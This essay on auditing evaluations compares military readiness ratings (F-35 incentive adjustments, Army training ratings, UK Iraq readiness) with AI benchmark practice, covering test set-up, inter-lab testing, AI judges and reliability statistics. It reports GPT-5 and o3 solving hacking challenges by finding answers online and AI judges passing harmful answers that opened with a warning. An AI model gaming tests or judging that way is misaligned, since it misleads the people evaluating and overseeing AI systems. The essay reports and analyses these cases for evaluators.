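GAO's *F-35 Sustainment*, published in June 2026, examines overrides that affected incentive payments. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 fighter programme paid the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, incentive fees when the full mission capable rate reached certain thresholds. This rate is the share of time that the aircraft can perform all of their missions. Each quarter the office and the company met to adjust the raw rate for problems outside the company's control. The contract listed the acceptable reasons for an adjustment, including delays caused by the military services.

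From 2020 through 2023, the adjustments lifted the rate to a higher fee threshold in 19 of 39 performance periods. Lockheed Martin collected more than $55 million in these fees, and GAO estimated that it would have earned about $30 million at the raw rates. It also collected more than $59 million in fees for supplying parts, compared with an estimated $30 million at the raw rates.

GAO reviewed the paperwork and concluded that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so an audit that checked only whether the two sides had followed the rules would have found little wrong. But the adjusted rate is meant to show how well Lockheed Martin handled what it controlled, which is a reasonable basis for paying a contractor, while the raw rate shows how often the aircraft were fully usable. The raw rate generally stagnated or fell over the period. An auditor should ask for both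 rates and check whether the two sides ever adjusted the rate downward when the company benefited from something it had not done.

The record-keeping was worse. The programme office calculated fees with a different formula from the one in the contract and did not document the change. Officials said the contract's formula overstated the company's performance, and GAO estimated the replacement saved the government $3.7 million. The change may well have been an improvement, but without a record nobody could check who had agreed to it or why. The office also gave GAO three versions of its fee spreadsheet, and officials said copying errors and poor version control may have caused the mistakes in them. Officials later matched the calculated payments to the invoices.

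According to Military Times, the programme office told Defense News that it agreed with the findings. Lockheed Martin's statement to the same outlet mentioned more than $2 billion in advance funding for spare parts, but not the adjustments.

### Fixing the set-up of an AI test

An AI evaluation has more settings than a readiness report, and many of them can change the score without anyone touching the model. An auditor needs the evaluator to fix at least these five in advance and disclose them with the result:

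| Choice | What to disclose | How a change can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task subset | Which tasks the evaluator ran, which it dropped, and why | Dropping tasks that the model fails raises the percentage. |
| Number of attempts | Tries per task, and how they combine into one score | Counting a task as solved after any success gives a higher score than averaging the tries. |
| Tools | Web search, code execution and the software around the model | A model with web search may find the answers online. |
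| Token budget | How much text the model may process and write, including its reasoning | A model that runs out fails tasks it could have finished. |
| Scorer version | The marking script, or the AI judge and its instructions | A more lenient scorer gives the same answers more marks. |

Between releases in early 2025, Anthropic changed both the problem set and the tools it used to test its models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems taken from real projects. It disclosed both changes in its announcements. In February, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 63.7 percent of the 489 problems that worked on the company's infrastructure. In May, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had solved 72.7 percent of all 500, without a planning tool that the older model had used.

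Because Anthropic gave the number of problems, anyone can calculate how much the first change could have affected the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored 62.3 percent if it had failed all 11 missing problems and 64.5 percent if it had solved them all. The different task set therefore explains little of the nine-point gain. The planning tool's effect can't be calculated this way, so an auditor would have to run the older model again without the tool.

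The number of attempts mattered more. The February announcement also reported a score of 70.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a set-up that made several attempts at each problem and used a scoring model to pick one. Comparing that figure with the newer model's 72.7 percent would show a gain of only 2.4 points.

An auditor also has to read what the model did, because recalculating a score from stored pass marks will not reveal every broken rule. NIST examined transcripts of several models' attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. The pass marks alone would not have distinguished these from legitimate solutions.

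A developer usually wants a high score on a coding benchmark that it advertises and a low score on a test that could delay a release. If its staff investigate only surprisingly high scores on the second kind of test, they will remove false successes but leave false failures, which biases the score in the developer's favour even if every correction is right. The written method should therefore specify in advance which transcripts people will read, regardless of the score.

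### What the new guidance asks for

NIST released AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It called the practices in the draft preliminary and took comments until 31 March, and it does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The NIST centre responsible has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, on which the centre asked for comments in November. Uplift is the help an AI system gives people beyond what they could do without it. Adoption of AI 800-2 is voluntary, so an evaluator who departs from it has broken no rule unless they promised to follow it. An auditor who uses the draft to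 judge an evaluation should cite it by date.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed instructions on elicitation in *Best Practice* (2026). The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, then write a protocol covering the test items, the prompts, how they query the model and the scoring.

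The network's most exact instruction is that evaluators should try out prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation.

The split is needed because the best score from several prompts is partly luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50 percent, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions. The best of the 20 scores will average about 59 percent by luck alone, if the luck is independent from prompt to prompt. Fresh questions remove that bias, but splitting a small benchmark leaves few questions for the final score. With only 25, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number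 of items matters more.

An auditor will get more use from the instructions on records. The network asks evaluators to keep:

- full logs of what the model received, what it produced and what it did in the test environment, with separate logs for any AI judge
- the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, and all settings
- a label on each run that identifies it as debugging, development or final
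- a note of every change to the protocol, with the reason and the effect on results

The labels help an auditor see whether the evaluator made several "final" runs and published the best one. The name of the serving company matters because the same model can score differently if two companies set different limits on text length or store its internal numbers with different precision.

The network does not say which of these practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. The logs matter most to an auditor, who can use them to redo a missing calculation, whereas nobody can recover a transcript that the evaluator did not keep.

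### When everyone follows a bad rule

Applying a flawed method exactly as written produces consistently wrong answers. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) shows this problem in the US Air Force's definition of "mission capable", which requires only that an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions. Tankers mainly refuel other aircraft in flight, but they also carry cargo and patients, so a tanker that can't refuel anything can still qualify. The stricter "fully mission capable" rate has the opposite fault, because it excludes a tanker that can refuel but can't do one of its other jobs.

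Together, the two rates give only upper and lower limits on the share of tankers able to refuel. If 70 percent of tankers were mission capable and 30 percent fully mission capable, that share could be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent, and recalculating both rates from perfect maintenance records would not narrow the range. In January 2025 the command responsible for the tankers told units to report any KC-46A, the newer of its two types, as not mission capable if it could not refuel. This rule is better, but it can lower the reported rate without any aircraft getting worse, so an auditor must reclassify the old figures before comparing them with the new ones. Outsiders cannot make that comparison at all, because GAO had to leave the actual rates out of its public report and, according to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues* (2026), the Air Force has decided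 to stop publishing them.

The Army went further in 2010 and ordered some units to report a rating that might be false. Units back from deployment entered a phase called RESET, which lasted six months for active units. To make these units easy to identify, the Army required them to report C-5 whatever their actual condition. C-5 means that a unit is going through a directed change in resources and is not prepared for its core mission. The reporting system accepted an overall C-5 only if one of the four underlying indicators was also a 5, so the Army told these units to report their training as a 5.

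GAO objected that leaders could no longer see how well RESET units were trained, although the Army, under its own rules, relied on them for emergencies at home and requests from commanders abroad. The Department of Defense replied that leaders could still check each unit's ratings on its essential tasks. GAO pointed out that those ratings were commanders' subjective judgements, and that units did not always make them properly. It recommended marking RESET units another way, and the department refused. A unit that disobeyed the order and reported its real training level would have failed a compliance check but given leaders better information.

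## Measuring whether repeated assessments agree

An auditor can find out how often evaluators who follow the same method still disagree by repeating some of the assessments and comparing the results. Each design in the table changes only one thing between repeats. If a second evaluator graded a different exercise on another day, the auditor couldn't tell whether the evaluator, the exercise or the day explained a change in the grade.

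| Source of disagreement | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | The person or AI judge who marks the performance | The performance, as a recording or stored transcript |
| Occasion | The day of the test | The evaluator, the tasks and the unit's members |
| Task sample | The tasks, chosen from the same kind | The evaluator and the unit or model |
| Laboratory | The team that sets up and runs the test | The model version and the benchmark |
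| Random variation in a model's output | Nothing, since the laboratory simply runs the test again | Every setting |

These designs work better for AI systems than for armies. A laboratory can run the same model a thousand times, but a battalion that repeats an attack has learned from its first attempt and may be tired. Recording the attack partly solves this problem, because any number of evaluators can grade the same recording.

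Rerunning an automated test can return stored results instead of new ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked AI judges to mark the same answers three times. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeats were exact copies because the service that passed on the requests had stored the earlier replies and was sending them back. Anand noticed because the logs included an identifier for each reply, without which the judges would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

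### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two evaluators watch recordings of the same 100 tasks and grade each one "trained" or "untrained":

| | Second evaluator: trained | Second evaluator: untrained |
|---|---|---|
| **First evaluator: trained** | 70 | 10 |
| **First evaluator: untrained** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 percent of the tasks, which sounds good. But each of them says "trained" 80 percent of the time, so they would often agree even if they graded at random without watching. Both would say "trained" on 64 percent of tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and "untrained" on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

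κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the two evaluators agreed on only 10 of the 30 tasks that at least one of them called untrained. Someone who wants to know which tasks a battalion cannot do would get quite different lists from the two evaluators.

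Kappa also depends on how common each grade is. If the evaluators had agreed on 40 trained and 40 untrained tasks and disagreed on the other 20, 10 in each direction, they would still have agreed 80 percent of the time, but chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.6. An auditor should therefore publish the whole table with kappa.

The basic version suits two fixed evaluators who sort items into unordered categories. The Army's actual scale is ordered, and a disagreement between "trained" and "untrained" is more serious than one between "trained" and "needs practice". For ordered scales, Caban recommends a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, and recommends other statistics for larger or changing panels. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance.

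Kappa has no natural cut-off for good agreement. One popular scale labels 0.375 "fair", but Caban points out that the scale was made for behavioural science and has no special authority in AI. When scores decide whether a system can be deployed, Caban proposes requiring at least 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. By either standard, the two evaluators above agree too little for their ratings to decide which battalion goes to war.

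### More evaluators, more tasks or more runs

Kappa measures how much evaluators disagree, but an auditor also wants to know how to make the result more reliable with the least effort. Lee Cronbach and colleagues designed generalizability theory for this and set it out in a 1972 book. It splits random error by source instead of putting it all into one term, as classical test theory does.

Suppose that several evaluators score several battalions on the same tasks. The scores vary partly because some battalions really are better (variance σ²_b). They also vary because a battalion may be unusually good or bad at a particular task (σ²_bt), because an evaluator may be unusually generous to a particular battalion (σ²_br), and for reasons that the design cannot separate (σ²_e). With n_t tasks and n_r evaluators, the error in comparing battalions is

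error variance = σ²_bt ÷ n_t + σ²_br ÷ n_r + σ²_e ÷ (n_t × n_r)

and the reliability of the comparison is

G = σ²_b ÷ (σ²_b + error variance)

An evaluator who is equally harsh on everyone does not affect this comparison, because the ranking stays the same. If the Army instead compared each score with a fixed pass mark, the harshness would matter, and the auditor would have to include it in the error.

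Adding tasks shrinks the first term of the formula, adding evaluators shrinks the second, and adding either shrinks the third. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan gives an example in which five tasks and three raters produce a coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks and one rater produce 0.82. The second design needs ten ratings per person instead of fifteen, but it is more reliable because people's performance varied a lot from task to task and the raters mostly agreed. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter found the same pattern in tests of schoolchildren and of military job performance. Raters could learn to judge complex tasks consistently, but a reliable measure needed many tasks. An army that can add either an evaluator or a task should therefore probably add the task, provided that its evaluators have clear standards.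 If the definitions are as loose as "significant shortcomings", disagreement among evaluators may be the larger problem.

AI judges can reverse this advice. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers and calculated what happens when a single judge marks more and more questions. The terms that contain n_t shrink towards zero, but the judge's tendency to favour particular systems remains, so G can never rise above

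σ²_s ÷ (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the real variation between systems and σ²_sj is the variation from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.798 for a single current judge. That is just below the conventional minimum of 0.8, so no number of questions would be enough. Five judges and 30 questions would be.

The ceiling depended heavily on what Anand asked the judges to do. They had been scoring each answer from 0 to 5. When they instead picked the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this out by showing every pair in both orders.

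A similar analysis of safety scores gave a much less certain answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares models across several safety benchmarks and several kinds of surrounding software, reports a G of 0.251, but with only five models, the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.879. About 59 percent of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Rerunning the same benchmarks would not reduce that variance, though adding benchmarks might. But if the models' ranking keeps changing from one benchmark to another, an auditor should question whether "safety" is a single quality that deserves a single score.

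### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A score of 70 percent can describe accuracy on the questions in a benchmark or estimate accuracy on all the questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy."

A model that always answers the same 70 questions in a 100-question benchmark correctly and always fails the other 30 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70 percent, and rerunning the test will give the same result. But a different 100 questions of the same kind might include more or fewer that it can't answer, so its generalized accuracy has a margin of about 9 points either way, which only new questions would narrow. If another model has a 70 percent chance of answering any of the questions correctly, running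 each question ten times would reduce its margin to less than 3 points.

To separate these two kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. A simple one looks like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly, a is the system's ability, and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary to calculate how much the score might change with new questions. Weapons testers use mixed models for a similar purpose. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the simplest version, in which each day of testing gets its own random shift so that the results can apply beyond the few days of testing.

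Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins than simpler calculations and showed where the variation came from. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. In one, the models solved word problems about small tables of data, and in the other, they judged whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task and extra runs to the logic task.

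The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, above all that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the wider set. But Bean and colleagues found that many benchmark makers choose questions partly because they are easy to obtain. The wider set also contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so generalized accuracy on hacking puzzles measures performance only on similar puzzles.

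### Comparing laboratories

None of these calculations reveals a mistake that a laboratory makes on every run. Finding such a mistake requires a second laboratory to test the same model independently. Government AI institutes have done this in three joint exercises, through the network that published guidance on elicitation in 2026.

In November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Singapore's score was 89.9 percent, the UK's was 94.8 and the US's was 96.4 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gaps to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the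 model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

The US and UK had reported margins of about half a point on their own scores. The original gap between Singapore and the US was 6.5 points, so those margins didn't show how much the choice of laboratory could change a score. An auditor should keep both the original and the corrected scores, because a laboratory working alone would have published its original score.

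The institutes also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. On a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers, the US scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. This time the difference came from prompting rather than a mistake. The US put more work into its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. The US score is more useful for judging what the model can do with careful prompting, but the UK score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

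The next exercise, in February 2025, compared languages more than laboratories. Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to see how they handled harmful requests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) also compares an AI judge with people. Each institute marked the answers in its own languages, so a difference between languages could also be a difference between markers. In one case, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the English marker thought the answer too vague to help anyone. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches with English to real differences in the answers, but the rest may come from the markers.

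In July 2025, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models as hacking agents. The testers agreed on the same basic settings, and each then varied some of them. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that rewording the agents' instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the limit on text from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) barely improved performance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F, so anyone using that finding would need to check the logs first.

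These results don't contradict those of November 2024, because the July text limit was already higher than the models could use productively. In July, the institutes also started from shared settings, so their results cannot show how much the results would have differed if each institute had designed its own test.

### AI systems as judges

Many AI evaluations produce too much text for people to mark, so evaluators use another AI model as the judge. Vij and colleagues checked their judge against human markers and found that the two disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent. Often the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

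Percentages like these have the same weakness as the 80 percent agreement between the two evaluators. For one set of harmful requests in Japanese, Vij and colleagues published the full counts, so it is possible to calculate kappa:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 400 | 400 |
| Judge and people agree | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
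| Of these, how many the judge caught | 41 | 11 |

The judge agreed with people more often on the second model but was worse at finding its bad answers. Agreement was higher because most of that model's answers were fine, which left less chance to disagree. In every disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that people rejected. A judge like this makes models look safer than they are, and marking more answers will not correct this bias.

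The human markers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have drawn them towards agreement. In the July 2025 exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. The disagreement rates were higher, averaging about 23 percent for one judge and 28 percent for another. Hiding the verdicts may explain some of the increase, but the judging was also harder because it involved long records of agents using tools. The models and tasks were also different.

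Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Korean reviewers in the February exercise often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind on seeing the same answer again. Anand compared AI judges with human experts on a set of article summaries and found that, relative to the real differences between the systems, the experts disagreed more than the AI judges about which systems were better. Anand also calculated that, on a fixed budget, adding a new question or a different judge always helped more than asking the same AI judge twice.

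### Agents that succeed only sometimes

In the July exercise, two models each made ten attempts at each of 79 relatively easy hacking tasks. One model had a mix of passes and failures on 57 percent of the tasks, and the other on 49 percent. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts may be enough to estimate the average success rate, but not to find rare successes.

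Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails every time. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the developers allowed it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The overall reliability score improved only slightly over the period while accuracy rose considerably, but that score also covers how well agents cope with reworded instructions and whether they can predict when they are likely to fail.

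Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore need different treatment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks each time. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but there is no such fix for the second.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it will complete a 50-step task 61 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. Real agents do better when they notice and repair their mistakes. Similarly, if a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag something in about 64 percent of harmless 50-step transcripts. An auditor who tests a judge only on short answers will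 miss this, so people should mark a sample of whole transcripts, step by step.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Evaluators who share a bias can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, even when their ratings are wrong. The generalizability formula will count their shared error as part of the battalion's true score. Some methods estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, but they require assumptions about how the evaluators' errors overlap.

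Anand's summary data show that judges can agree much more with one another without becoming much more correct. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The match between the judges' ranking of the systems and that of three human experts, where 1 is a perfect match, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and then stopped improving.

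In another of Anand's tests, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a mixed panel is less likely to share a mistake. Running one model through two providers produced almost no disagreement, so the second provider added almost no independent check. Laboratories that use the same code can also share its mistakes. In November 2024, the institutes found Singapore's error only because the other two had written different code. If all three had used Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90 percent, and nobody would have looked for a mistake. In July 2025, the institutes used a shared version of one hacking benchmark, and a fault in it could have lowered everyone's scores equally.

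## Comparing readiness ratings with harder exercises and with war

Evaluators who share a mistake can agree perfectly, so an auditor also has to compare their ratings with something outside the evaluation. Where ground truth is missing, the auditor needs an observable result as a stand-in criterion. For a battalion, this might be its performance in a harder exercise or, if the auditor can wait for one, in a war. A war isn't automatically the better test, because it happens only once and many things besides readiness affect how it goes.

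### Seven battalions at the combat training centers

In its 1991 audit, GAO compared the ratings of seven battalions with their performance at combat training centers, where units fight a dedicated opposing force under independent observation. At the National Training Center in California, the opposing force had 2,800 people, used Soviet tactics and drove American vehicles modified to look Soviet. Laser equipment registered hits, and observers taped the radio traffic and filmed the battles. The exercises lasted 11 to 14 days.

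Training at home was easier. Of nine exercises that GAO discusses, only two made units defend against simulated air attacks, and none included enemy artillery attacks or the loss of key leaders. One infantry battalion practised against a single platoon of engineers.

GAO compared each battalion's reported training rating and its commander's latest grades for the essential tasks with any comments on those tasks in the centers' evaluations. The commanders' grades came mostly from home training. All seven battalions did worse than their grades and ratings indicated. Five had reported C-1 for training, meaning they needed at most 14 more days to be fully trained, but they had still not mastered many of their essential tasks at the end of a 14-day exercise.

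| Battalion and task | Commander's grade | At the center |
|---|---|---|
| Field artillery: provide fire support | Trained | It gave no effective fire support during the entire exercise, and once fired mines at the wrong time and place. |
| Light infantry: attack by air | Trained | It landed in the wrong place and suffered casualties from friendly fire. |
| Mechanized infantry: react to a chemical attack | Trained | Of 125 soldiers observed, 114 did not react properly. |
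| Light infantry: fight an enemy met on the move | Needs practice | Some platoons got lost for 12 hours or more. |

Losing the platoons doesn't clearly contradict the commander's grade, because "needs practice" already implied shortcomings. Several of GAO's examples are like this. An auditor who repeats the comparison should count only performances that are inconsistent with the grade, which is difficult because the Army's definitions left so much to the commander's judgement.

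Evaluators had also left many tasks untested. Four of the seven battalions had an outside evaluation at home before they went to a center. In three of those four, the evaluators skipped most of the essential tasks for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare. In two, they skipped many other parts of the mission, such as breaching obstacles or replacing key leaders. The Defense Department replied that units were evaluated on other tasks at other times, but these outside evaluations happened only about once every 18 months.

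Officers at several units gave GAO another reason for the high ratings. They said that evaluators often softened their comments to avoid damaging a commander's career, and that they discussed serious weaknesses informally but left them out of the formal report. This is testimony, and nobody counted how often it happened. An auditor could find out by sitting in on the informal discussions and checking which weaknesses reached the written report.

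### Were the centers a fair test?

GAO chose its seven battalions by judgement, so its finding that all seven did worse at a center than their ratings indicated doesn't support a statistical estimate for all battalions. If the sample had been random, the same result would have implied, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 65 percent of all battalions would do worse than their ratings indicated. To support a broader conclusion, GAO relied on officials throughout the Army, who said it was well known that units generally did better at home than at the centers.

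Even the make-up of the sample is a little unclear. GAO lists only six active battalions in its description of its method. The seventh may have been a National Guard tank battalion. The auditors visited one Guard battalion at a center, and one tank battalion in their results has ratings for April and July but not for the months between, which is consistent with the quarterly reporting of Guard units.

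A larger problem is that almost any unit will do worse on a harder test. Leaders who use ratings to choose between battalions mainly need the ranking to be right. If C-1 battalions did better at the centers than C-2 battalions, the ratings would still help leaders choose, even if they were all too generous. GAO did not test the ranking, and its sample was unsuitable for that. The sample covered five kinds of battalion, with five units rated C-1, two rated C-2 and none rated lower.

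The evidence is better on whether a C-1 rating was literally true, meaning that the battalion was within 14 days of being fully trained. Units prepared intensively before a visit, and Army officials said they were at their best when they finished one. If a battalion still couldn't do many of its tasks at the end of a visit, it is hard to believe that it had been within 14 days of full training before it arrived. But the exercise was not 14 days of practice at the weakest tasks, so a battalion that spent the time on those tasks might have come closer to full training.

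Officials at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command also objected that the centers were too challenging, with an opposing force more formidable than any likely enemy and more stress than real war. Other officials disagreed. If the first group was right, a battalion could lose at a center and still win a war. This could explain some of the results, such as the attack in which the opposing force destroyed two-thirds of the mechanized battalion's task force. It does not explain well why 114 soldiers reacted wrongly to a chemical attack, or why a landing was made in the wrong place, because facing a weaker enemy would not have prevented either mistake. In other harder tests, an auditor can likewise separate failures that depend on the opponent's strength from failures at the task itself.

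GAO also had to use judgement to piece together the comments on each essential task, because the centers organised their evaluations by mission and by battlefield function. A reader who knows that a commander rated a task "trained" may notice failures more readily than successes. A second reader could grade the centers' comments without seeing the commander's grades, and the auditor could then compare the two sets of grades.

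### What became of the recommendations

GAO recommended that the Army base its training ratings on performance at the centers. The Defense Department objected that a unit went to a center only about once in a commander's two-year tour, so the result would soon be out of date. It added that some units never went, and that readiness depended on much more than one short exercise.

GAO agreed that a result from a center would go out of date, and clarified that it would serve as a baseline. Commanders would update it every month to reflect later training and the loss of key people. Units that did not go to the centers would keep the old system. This was a good answer because the existing ratings went out of date too. Four battalions did little or no unit training for three months after their visits. The artillery battalion also replaced nearly 60 percent of its key leaders but kept reporting C-1.

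According to GAO's record of what followed, the department still considered it inadvisable to base the ratings on results from the centers. There was more progress on the recommendation for clearer criteria. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a study in January 1992, and the Army planned to introduce a new assessment model that October.

The record lists five of the seven recommendations as implemented, including the one that contains the proposal for a new baseline. GAO closed that recommendation because RAND had drafted better evaluation packages for the centers, although the department had rejected the baseline, according to the same entry. Judging an audit's influence therefore requires reading the explanations as well as the labels.

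### Seven shortages in Iraq

*Assessing and Reporting Military Readiness* (2005), by the UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, concluded that recent operations had "largely validated" the accuracy of the armed forces' readiness reports. The main evidence was the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the British armed forces, a unit at five days' readiness should be able to leave its barracks within five days, but it may need more training when it arrives. Units report on their people, equipment, training and logistic support, and the Ministry of Defence grades the results from green (satisfactory) through yellow and amber to red (critical weakness).

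The National Audit Office began with shortages that it had described in an earlier report on the war. It listed seven and gave a "yes" or "no" for whether the ministry had identified each one before the war. All seven got a "yes":

- low stocks of supplies
- trouble with long-distance communications
- dependence on hired ships and aircraft
- industry's difficulty in filling gaps quickly
- too few specialists
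- difficulty in locating supplies after they arrived
- shortfalls in nuclear, biological and chemical protection supplies

The table's source is the Ministry of Defence, which ran the readiness system. The auditors had established the shortages independently, but the claim that the system had predicted them came from the ministry. An outside auditor would want to check the dated pre-war reports and how serious each warning was, because a vague remark that supplies might be hard to track is much weaker evidence than an amber or red grade.

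The seven cases also overlap. Low stocks, industry's inability to replace them and the lack of chemical protection supplies are partly the same problem. Dependence on hired transport was a standing arrangement that the ministry considered a manageable risk, so identifying it required little foresight.

Choosing only problems that actually occurred causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose that two reporting systems each cover 50 areas, and shortages then occur in seven of them:

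| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with a warning | 10 | 45 |
| Shortages that the system predicted | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Warnings with no shortage afterwards | 3 | 38 |
| Share of warnings that came true | 70% | 16% |

Both systems would get seven out of seven in the National Audit Office's table, but System B's warnings would be of little use to a commander. To tell the systems apart, the auditor has to start from every warning issued before the war and count the false alarms. Some warnings will look like false alarms because people acted on them in time, so the auditor also has to check what the ministry did after each one.

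The seven shortages were about supplies, transport, communications and staffing, not about whether a brigade could attack or defend, which the American training ratings try to assess. The comparison therefore gives some support to the logistics reports but almost none to judgements about fighting ability. Despite a correct warning, the ministry had accepted low stocks, partly because it expected industry to make up the difference in time, which proved extremely difficult. The National Audit Office sensibly recommended that future reports state how confident the ministry was in its planned remedies.

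#### The missing body armour

The readiness system had not identified a shortage of enhanced body armour, which has ceramic plates that can stop a high-velocity bullet. The National Audit Office reported the shortage but did not count it against the system. The ministry had decided just before the fighting began to issue the armour to everyone going to Iraq, and the auditors argued that no readiness system could predict such a change.

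That is a fair defence of a system that only checks units against existing requirements, but a weaker one if the system is supposed to show whether forces are ready for the next war, because wars often change what soldiers need. The sudden decision may also not have been the only cause of the shortage. In January 2004, an opposition motion in the UK Parliament complained that about 200,000 sets issued since 1989 seemed to have disappeared. If many of them were missing, the shortage was partly due to a failure to keep track of equipment, which a readiness report could reasonably cover.

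Counting the armour as a miss would change the result from seven out of seven to seven out of eight, which is still good. But an auditor who decides what to exclude after seeing the outcome can explain away almost any miss.

#### The committee and the minister

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined the same subject and sounded much less satisfied. Its first conclusion, which the UK government published with its replies in April 2006, was that an average of about 30 percent of the armed forces had serious weaknesses in their peacetime readiness over the year to September 2005. The committee also said that the improved system for tracking supplies had not been tested in the critical first stage of a deployment. The ministry conceded that it had not had a chance to test the system at the peak of a large operation.

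In a statement carried in DefenceTalk's *Military Readiness Increasing* (2006), Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, said it was wrong to infer that a third of the forces would struggle to deploy. He found it "somewhat surprising" that the committee had drawn such conclusions from the same evidence as the auditors. No forces had critical weaknesses, and 79 percent had no serious ones in September 2005. According to the statement, a serious weakness made it difficult, but not impossible, to have a unit ready on time.

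The two sets of figures are compatible, since one is a yearly average and the other is for a single month near the end of that year. The verdicts are also compatible, because the auditors were mostly judging the reporting system and the committee was mostly judging the forces. If the system correctly reports serious weaknesses in 30 percent of units, it is working well even though the state of the forces is worrying. Neither verdict shows whether units with amber ratings would do worse in a war than units with green ones.

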